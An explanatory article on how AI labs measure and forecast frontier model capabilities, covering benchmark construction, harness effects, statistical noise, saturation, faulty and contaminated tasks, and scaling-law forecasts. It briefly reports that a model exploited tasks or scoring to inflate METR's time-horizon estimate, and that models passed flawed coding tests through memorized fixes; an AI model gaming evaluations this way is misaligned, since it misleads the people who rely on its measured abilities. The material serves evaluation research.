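# How AI labs measure and forecast the progress of their models, and how accurate such forecasts have been

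## What AI labs measure and forecast, and for whom

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as labs, employ staff to find out what their newest models can do and to estimate what the next ones will do. They need these staff because nobody can tell a model's abilities from its design. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and the staff can find out whether it can then solve an organic chemistry problem or fix a faulty program only by giving it the task. Forecasts depend on the same tests, because a lab must decide how to measure ability in chemistry before it can estimate how good next year's model will be at it.

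Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. An evaluation (or "eval") is any procedure that tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a specialist might probe the model for an afternoon, or the model might have to break into a simulated computer network. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that people can run it on many models and compare the results.

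GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions that experts with doctorates wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in November 2023, well below the 70% that human experts reached. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. The average gain was about two points a month. At that pace, scores would have passed 100% within about four more months, so the pace could not have continued on this test, however much the models improved.

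A benchmark in that condition is close to saturation, the point at which it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026) that benchmarks become popular when models get perhaps 20% of the tasks right, because researchers then have something to improve on. Near the top, she said, a further gain of a tenth of a point means almost nothing. Because scores on older science tests were crowded near the top, OpenAI released a harder test, FrontierScience, in December 2025. At its launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. The research score is more useful to a forecaster because it has more room to rise.

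A score describes a model in a particular set-up. The harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies prompts, tools and memory and sets limits on time or cost. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the model's best performance. Both can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget they tried. OpenAI seems right to treat such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

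Measurements can also overstate a model's ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. OpenAI reports that METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the task or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

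The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. Testers keep the harness and budget fixed when comparing two models, but build the strongest set-up a capable user might plausibly build when they want to learn whether a model could do a task at all. OpenAI gives its two GPQA scores without the settings behind them, so some of the rise may come from better prompting or longer thinking time. This is a guess, but it has some support, because OpenAI found that its models answered more accurately on FrontierScience when they thought for longer.

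### What a lab can forecast

The narrowest forecast predicts the score a model now in training will reach when training ends. The lab knows the model's size and training data, and it can test smaller, similar models or partly trained copies. Within weeks or months, the lab will test the finished model itself and learn whether the forecast was right.

Forecasting when a capability will arrive is harder. The model that will have it may not exist yet, and its arrival depends on investment and on ideas that nobody has had. The forecaster must also pick a test to stand for the capability, and how the forecast question resolves (is settled by the actual outcome) depends on that choice. Suppose someone had asked in late 2023 whether any model would score above 90% on GPQA before 2026. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.2 would resolve the question as a yes. If the question had required an independent run,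 or one with a fixed thinking budget, OpenAI's figure would not have been enough. The question "When will models match experts in science?" could not have been resolved until the parties agreed whether 70% on a set of exam questions amounts to matching experts.

A lab may also try to forecast the effect of a capability in use, such as how much faster scientists work or how much paid labour a model takes over. OpenAI, for example, wrote that harder benchmarks would help "measure and forecast models' ability to accelerate scientific research". It acknowledges, however, that benchmark scores do not fully capture this effect. The FrontierScience benchmark consists of constrained problems written by experts, and does not test whether a model can invent new hypotheses or work with real experimental equipment. OpenAI says that the discoveries a model helps to produce ultimately matter most.

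The same gap exists in programming. A coding benchmark typically counts a task as solved if the model's code passes a set of automatic tests, but Glaese pointed out that the people who maintain the software might not accept code that passes. In the same interview, her colleague Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Evals team, asked for measurements of how much people use AI at work, how much it speeds them up and how much it replaces them. A lab can therefore forecast a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how much the model will affect people's work.

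### Who uses the results

Researchers use these measurements the most. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on how labs train models, says that every training decision in the course, from the mix of data to the choice of which version ships, rests on benchmark numbers. During a training run, the lab saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and tests them. Anthropic wants hundreds of evaluations to run reliably on such checkpoints, and engineers who can investigate an odd result while the run is still going. An unexpected drop in a score may come from the model or from a fault in the testing software, and the two need different fixes.

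Labs also use evaluation results to guide training. In an advertisement for a research job on its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), OpenAI asks for evaluations that expose the next set of failures, which staff then turn into training data, product fixes or new research. This complicates forecasting, because a lab that predicts a higher score on a test can also decide to train its model for the abilities the test measures.

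Managers need measurements and forecasts to decide what to release and how to allocate computing power. A large training run occupies expensive chips for a long time, and managers have to commit to it based on an estimate of the final scores. Testing also uses chips and staff. According to the published summary of *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, an interview with the OpenAI research scientist Noam Brown, OpenAI prioritizes building more capable models over exploring the limits of its existing ones, and Brown believes that current models have considerable abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. If he is right, some forecasts start from an underestimate of what current models can do.

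Safety staff are concerned instead with the most a model could do in the wrong hands or when acting by itself. At OpenAI they follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's public rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. Watkins said it covers three areas: biological risk, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research together with models' ability to act autonomously. Stronger safeguards take time to build, so a measurement made just before a release comes late for safety staff. In the job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, OpenAI accordingly makes its Preparedness team responsible for "monitoring and predicting the evolving capabilities of frontier AI systems" and for keeping safeguards on schedule for threats that may arise later.

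An estimate that is too high leads to spending and delay for protection the model does not yet need, whereas one that is too low can let the public have access to a dangerous capability before the protection is ready. Elicitation matters for the same reason. The summary of Brown's interview includes the complaint that labs' safety policies often don't specify the budget at which testers should look for dangerous capabilities. Without a specified budget, a model may test below a danger level only because the testers stopped early.

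### How the labs organise the work

The labs' job advertisements are the most detailed public account of who measures and forecasts their models' progress. As recruitment material, they show what a company wants its staff to do, but not how good the resulting estimates are or how often managers act on them.

The best-known group at OpenAI is the Frontier Evals team. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* (March 2026) describes a team that builds environments (simulated settings in which a model works on tasks) to "measure and steer" the company's models. The results guide decisions on training, safety and launches, so the team serves all the users above. It ran evaluations for models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It also released several public benchmarks, including GDPval, which covers office work in many professions, and SWE-bench Verified, which covers repairs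 to real software.

SWE-bench Verified began as an internal safety measurement at OpenAI and became a standard by which the whole industry compared coding models, until OpenAI gave it up in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to track how well models could program, as one ingredient of their ability to automate research, and took up SWE-bench, an academic benchmark from Princeton. Watkins recounts that the staff then noticed models failing some tasks because the tasks themselves were faulty. Frontier Evals worked with the company's human data team, which recruits and manages outside experts, to have nearly a hundred professional software engineers check the problems. Glaese says that each problem needed three independent reviews, since a reviewer has to understand the surrounding program before judging whether a test is fair. About 500 tasks remained. GDPval came out of the same partnership, with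 people from the professions it covers writing tasks, model answers and marking schemes. OpenAI keeps other tests internal, and Watkins said that it would probably not release evaluations built on its own research code.

The team's place in the company seems to have changed. A later advertisement under the same title, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, places the post in Agent Post-Training, the group that trains the agents OpenAI sells. New staff are to study the reliability and variance of the company's measurements, build training environments, and help steer the largest training runs. Combining measurement with training makes sense because people who see where a model fails are well placed to fix it. The risk is that the tests and training material become similar, so that a high score is weaker evidence of how well the model does on tasks that resemble neither.

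That advertisement does not name forecasting among the duties. The closest it comes is a promise that the successful candidate will "see the future first". But the team's head, Tejal Patwardhan, discussed measuring and forecasting on the OpenAI Podcast of 16 June 2026, in an episode titled "Why Tejal Patwardhan stopped underestimating the models". The title implies that her expectations had been too low, but it is weak evidence of how large or frequent her errors were, because it contains no dated estimate to compare with an outcome.

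Other OpenAI teams besides Frontier Evals also do this work, including Preparedness and a team for agent safety. The agent safety team builds evaluations and measurements of live products to catch emerging risks and check whether its own remedies work. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes another team, named for recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to speed up and eventually carry out AI research. That team designs evaluations and trains models to gain abilities they lack.

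Anthropic's job advertisements focus on the training run. The older *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* asked for tests that would let researchers, decision makers and the public understand the abilities and personality of Claude, the company's model. A more recent posting asks for "clear, defensible metrics" for much the same audience, but the engineers now also test the model during training and maintain the dashboards that researchers and leadership use to track its condition. Anthropic also wants someone to coordinate evaluation during critical training runs, so that results arrive in time to affect the run.

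Google DeepMind separates the software that runs evaluations more sharply from the evaluations themselves. *Software Engineer, Gemini Eval Infra, DeepMind* advertises a job on a platform team whose software runs evaluations for the whole organisation, which the company calls "the steering wheel of AI progress". *Staff Software Engineer, Gemini Evals, GenAI, DeepMind* describes a job on another team, whose engineers are to work with researchers to anticipate what future frontier models will require of the testing system. This is a practical kind of forecasting, because if the next model can work on one task for hours, someone must already have built a test that can run that long.

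Google DeepMind also has a dedicated safety group, the Frontier Safety Mitigation team, which is part of Gemini Safety. The company ties the team's work to the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart to OpenAI's rules. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* lists duties that include building evaluations for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

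Google DeepMind's job posting *Senior Research Scientist, Gemini Release Evaluations, DeepMind* is for a scientist who will find gaps in the existing tests for new Gemini releases and build harder ones. The scientist will also study how results on fixed test sets relate to what happens in live user traffic. Anyone who wants to predict a model's effects from its forecast test scores needs to understand this relationship.

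## How a benchmark is built and scored, and when it stops being useful

OpenAI built GDPval, its benchmark of office work, to make test scores better reflect the work people are paid for. Professionals based the tasks on things they had produced in their own jobs, and other professionals judge the results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got from a list of occupations to a score, and nearly every choice the team made affects what the score means.

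### From an occupation to a score

The team took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it chose the occupations that earned the most in total wages and consisted mainly of digital work. GPT-4o labelled each task in the US Department of Labor's database of jobs as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. The resulting test excludes manual work and covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

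OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years of experience in the occupation (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten as a task writer. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the finished product that the professional would hand over. At least three people reviewed every task, and OpenAI's models flagged possible mistakes for the writers to consider. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The average task takes an experienced professional about seven hours.

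A sales presentation or a legal memo has no answer key, so GDPval scores such work by comparison. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes guess which company's model had produced a file. For example, xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

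In the first results, from autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of seven models. Graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the professional's. That figure includes ties, so the model beat professionals less often than that. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI's own models had improved roughly linearly, from a 12.5% win rate for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

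Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first, reviewing its output, and doing the whole task by hand if the output was not good enough. If M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the task takes a human and w the model's win rate, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. For GPT-5, H averaged 404 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and M was under five minutes. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Comparing only the model's working time with the human's would have given a factor of 90. The estimate leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, and a second group of experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as disastrous.

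GDPval prompts contain everything the model needs to know, but requests at work rarely do. When the team cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The test also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a company's own software. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a model can do well-specified assignments, but weaker evidence that it can do a whole job.

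Few outsiders could afford 2,000 hours of expert grading, so OpenAI published the 220 tasks with an automated grader based on GPT-5. The team measured agreement between two graders by counting a model's win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the difference between the graders' verdicts from 1. Agreement was 66% between the automated grader and human experts, and 71% among the experts. Neither figure is high, since two graders who picked winners by coin toss would score 50%. The automated grader was also less reliable on the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

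### Questions with checkable answers

Scoring takes much less effort when the question writers can say in advance what a correct answer contains, as they do in OpenAI's FrontierScience. For its olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national team coaches wrote questions whose answer is a number, an expression or a short phrase. For its research part, 45 scientists wrote longer problems, each with a marking scheme worth ten points, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven. GPT-5 marks the answers in both parts.

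GPT-5.2's 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems therefore come from different kinds of marking. A research answer that earns six points out of ten adds nothing to the score. If many of GPT-5.2's answers fell just short of the pass mark, a slightly better model could score far higher, and a forecaster who saw only the 25% would have no warning. OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown that would show whether this is the case.

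OpenAI also removed some questions that its own internal models had answered correctly. This keeps the test hard, but it lowers those models' starting scores compared with what they would get on new, equally difficult questions. OpenAI expects the test to be somewhat biased against its own models compared with other companies' models.

The full benchmark has over 700 questions. OpenAI published 160 and kept the rest private as a held-out set, so that nobody can train a model on them. The held-out questions help detect contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model that does much better on the published questions than on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the published ones before.

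### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If each task is either passed or failed, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points for 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's published set, and 2.2 points for 500 tasks. Roughly 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the score on a very large set of similar tasks, so 50% on 220 tasks is compatible with about 43% to 57% on the larger set.

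GDPval's standard error is at most 3.4 points, because averaging nine comparisons per task removes some of the random variation in the model's attempts and the graders' tastes. Averaging can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. FrontierScience is noisier because it is smaller. GPT-5.2 scored 25% on its 60 research problems, with a standard error of 5.6 points, and 77% on its 100 olympiad questions, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad questions, and that one-point gap is too small to rank the two models.

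The difference between two models' scores includes the noise in both. If the errors were independent, two models scoring near 50% on 220 tasks would need to differ by more than 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. But both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and a somewhat smaller gap is enough.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. That would be expensive at GDPval's grading costs, and it would reduce only the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Adding tasks would not correct errors caused by faulty tasks or an unsuitable harness.

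### What the harness adds

The software around the model can matter more than the choice of tasks, but its effect in GDPval was modest. A longer prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its finished files to images and check them before submitting raised its win rate by 5 points.

The effect was large on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model, on the same day and the same set of games.

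The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary when it grows too long (compaction).

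The two headline scores also differ in how long the model thought. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at "max" effort and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness at "high" effort. Comparing these scores understates the effect of the harness, because at "high" effort in both, Astra scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With thinking switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

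OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the weak results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh, and that it also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the published games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the main point.

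ARC Prize now reports both figures, arguing that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the comparison that spread in the press was between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness alone, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. A forecast of "the best ARC-AGI-3 score" made in August 2026 could have been almost exactly right or nearly 40 points out, depending on which harness was used to judge it.

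### When a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the scores of the best models are too close together to separate statistically and lie near the highest score that seems reachable. People often use the term more loosely, to mean that models have reached human level or come close to 100%. The paper's definition does not depend on human level, since a test can still distinguish between models after they have all passed the human average. If the best models are bunched together at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

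One index of benchmark saturation uses the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. Dividing this gap by its standard error gives a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger.

In the formula for the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks, n, with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. They therefore treat a test with 500 questions as if it had about 22. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the five best models in their data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With the square root, the standard error of that one-point gap is 3.4 points and the index is 0.92, which they class as very high saturation. With the full 500 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index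 drops to 0.14, which they would class as low. In either case, a one-point gap would be too small for an ordinary statistical test to separate the models.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this matters across their whole collection. When they used n instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, out of five, but the order from least to most saturated changed little. Their headline result, that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated, is therefore less reliable than their findings about which benchmarks saturate more than others.

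Of the 14 properties they recorded for each benchmark, two stood out: older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks were more saturated. The age result is plausible, since developers have had longer to tune their models to an old test and its questions have had longer to leak. The size result is partly built into the method, because the index includes the number of tasks. Building larger benchmarks is still useful advice, because more tasks can reveal differences between models that a smaller test would miss.

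Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but mostly because they were newer. Akhtar and colleagues report that benchmarks written by experts resist saturation better, although the groups they compared also differed in age. They found no advantage for private test sets, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

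OpenAI has a different plan for postponing saturation in GDPval. Once models win nearly every comparison with human professionals, it can replace the professionals' work with a strong model's and keep measuring win rates. The test would still distinguish new models from one another, but forecasters would lose the continuous series, because a 60% win rate against last year's model is not on the same scale as a 60% win rate against an accountant.

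### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also stop being useful because too many of its tasks are faulty, and SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python programs, each with the fix that the programmers eventually accepted. A model receives the report and the program as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set checks that the bug is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

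Programmers had written each of the original SWE-bench tests to check one particular repair, and many of these tests rejected other repairs that were just as good. OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the problems and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Even with the tasks fixed, different companies' scores were not strictly comparable. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, records that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because the others would not run reliably on their systems. Epoch uses 484, and calculates that leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most about 3 points, and usually far less. Changing the harness had a bigger effect. When Epoch upgraded its software and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly.

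By then progress at the top had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

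The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details the problem description did not specify. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One of these problems came from a fix for three separate bugs. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

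The audit concentrated on problems that models fail, so it was bound to find tests that are too strict and unlikely to find ones that are too lenient. The 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 problems outside the audit may include more. Epoch, which had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that such a parameter was added in a later version of the program. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task, for up to 15 rounds, to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced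 a problem description and its exact fix from only the task's ID number.

The recitations show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. They are also compatible with Akhtar and colleagues' failure to find an advantage for private tests. If every company's training data contain the same leaked answers, all the scores rise together and overstate what the models can do, but the gaps between models, and therefore their ranking, may change little.

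In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

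For this second audit, OpenAI used AI agents as well as people. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the programs and tests then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Neither count includes any faulty tasks among the 445 that the filter passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It now hopes experienced programmers will write benchmarks specifically for testing models, much as professionals wrote GDPval.

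### FrontierMath and the effect of faulty tasks on forecasts

Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark instead of abandoning it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built with funding from OpenAI. Its most difficult part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch's page on the second version of Tier 4, from June 2026, describes a corrected set of 43 problems. The same update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

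Tier 4 then saturated within three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in its September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports 97.6%, which corresponds to 42 of the 43 problems. It adds that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The launch score of 5% and the final score of 98% are for different sets of problems, so the difference between them does not measure progress exactly, but it is far too large for the corrections alone to explain.

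Faulty tasks distort forecasts because they lower the ceiling, the highest score that a model can reach in practice. If the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified are impossible and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is 83.6%. When the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, the failure rate on all problems fell by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%. On the sound problems alone, it would have fallen by more than two thirds, from about 10% to 3%. A forecaster who looked only at the published scores would have seen progress slowing, even though the models were improving quickly on the solvable problems.

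The same ceiling can also make a forecast too high. A forecast of another six points in the next six months would have put the score at about 87%. If the assumption holds, no model could legitimately reach that score, however much better it became at programming.

In practice, a ceiling is rarely this sharp. GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible problems, worth 6 points of the score, and contamination is the likely reason for at least some of them. On SWE-bench Pro, the best model scored 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks were broken, partly because some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If every other broken task were impossible, the ceiling would be between 75% and 77%, still below the best model's score. Models must therefore have also passed some tasks with unfair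 tests, either because they guessed what the tests checked for or because they had memorized the original repair.

A forecaster needs to know whether a benchmark's faults raise or lower scores, not just how many tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and wrong answer keys lower scores, while lenient tests and leaked answers raise them. People usually find these faults late, because they rarely re-examine a task until models have solved most of the others. OpenAI first audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, when outside forecasters had already made predictions about its scores.

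## Predicting a model's scores from smaller training runs

A lab has an advantage over outside forecasters because it can train small models before a large one and see how the results improve with size. Most of this work concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers track progress with the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On a single token, the loss is 0.69 if p was 50% and 0.22 if p was 80%. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss, or a score, to the computation used in training. The lab fits the formula to the results of small models and uses it to predict the results at the size it plans to train.

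### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI could not try out many settings on a run as large as GPT-4's, so it developed training methods that behave predictably at different sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company tested this by forecasting GPT-4's final loss with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation used in training, and b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the rest of the loss, aC^b, by the same factor, 10^b.

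OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate. However, OpenAI plotted the amount of computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, which it kept secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

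Such a forecast also depends on how thoroughly the lab tunes the small models' hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 did it predict accurately. Good combinations are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

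A lab that puts the same small effort into tuning every model size will therefore tend to hurt its smallest models' scores most. The fitted curve is then too steep, and the forecast for the large model is too optimistic. Mistakes of this kind have misled labs about how to train large models. The two most influential studies of scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about whether extra computation should go mainly into bigger models or equally into bigger models and more text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mostly affect small models. By then, labs had trained several large models on too little text.

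### GPT-4's coding scores

The loss on internal code means little to most users, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that, averaged over a set of problems,

−ln(pass rate) ≈ αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive. The small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation.

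Suppose the pass rate is 10% at 1/1,000 of the final computation and 22% at 1/100. Then −ln(pass rate) falls from 2.30 to 1.51, which is 66% of the earlier value. Under the power law, it falls to 66% of its previous value with every further tenfold increase:

| Share of final computation | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.51 | 22% |
| 1/10 | 1.00 | 37% |
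| 1 (forecast) | 0.65 | 52% |

The calculation assumes that the law holds across a hundredfold increase in computation for which the lab has no data, and that the lab trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. It also assumes that both measured pass rates are exact. If the pass rate at 1/100 of the computation were 20% instead of 22%, the forecast would drop from 52% to 46%.

OpenAI applies the law only to sets of problems, because larger models sometimes do worse on an individual problem. Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates in a set amounts to taking their geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. A forecast of 52% would therefore mean an average pass rate of at least 52%.

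The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. These results are good evidence that a lab can forecast improvement on problems that small models sometimes solve, but they are little help in predicting when a model will first solve a problem that every small model fails, which safety staff often need to know.

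A trend can also reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It planned to register more predictions before large training runs and hoped that other labs would do the same.

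### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Before training the largest version of Llama 3, Meta wanted to forecast its scores on standard benchmarks from smaller training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this version has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps). The smaller runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, so the largest of them used about 1/3,800 of the final run's computation.

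Meta first used the small models to relate computation to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer to a benchmark question. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this probability into accuracy, using both the small models and its older Llama 2 models. The Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of Llama 3's computation, covered part of the gap between the small models and the final one. But they were trained on different data and split text into tokens differently, so Meta was assuming that a given probability corresponds to the same accuracy in both families.

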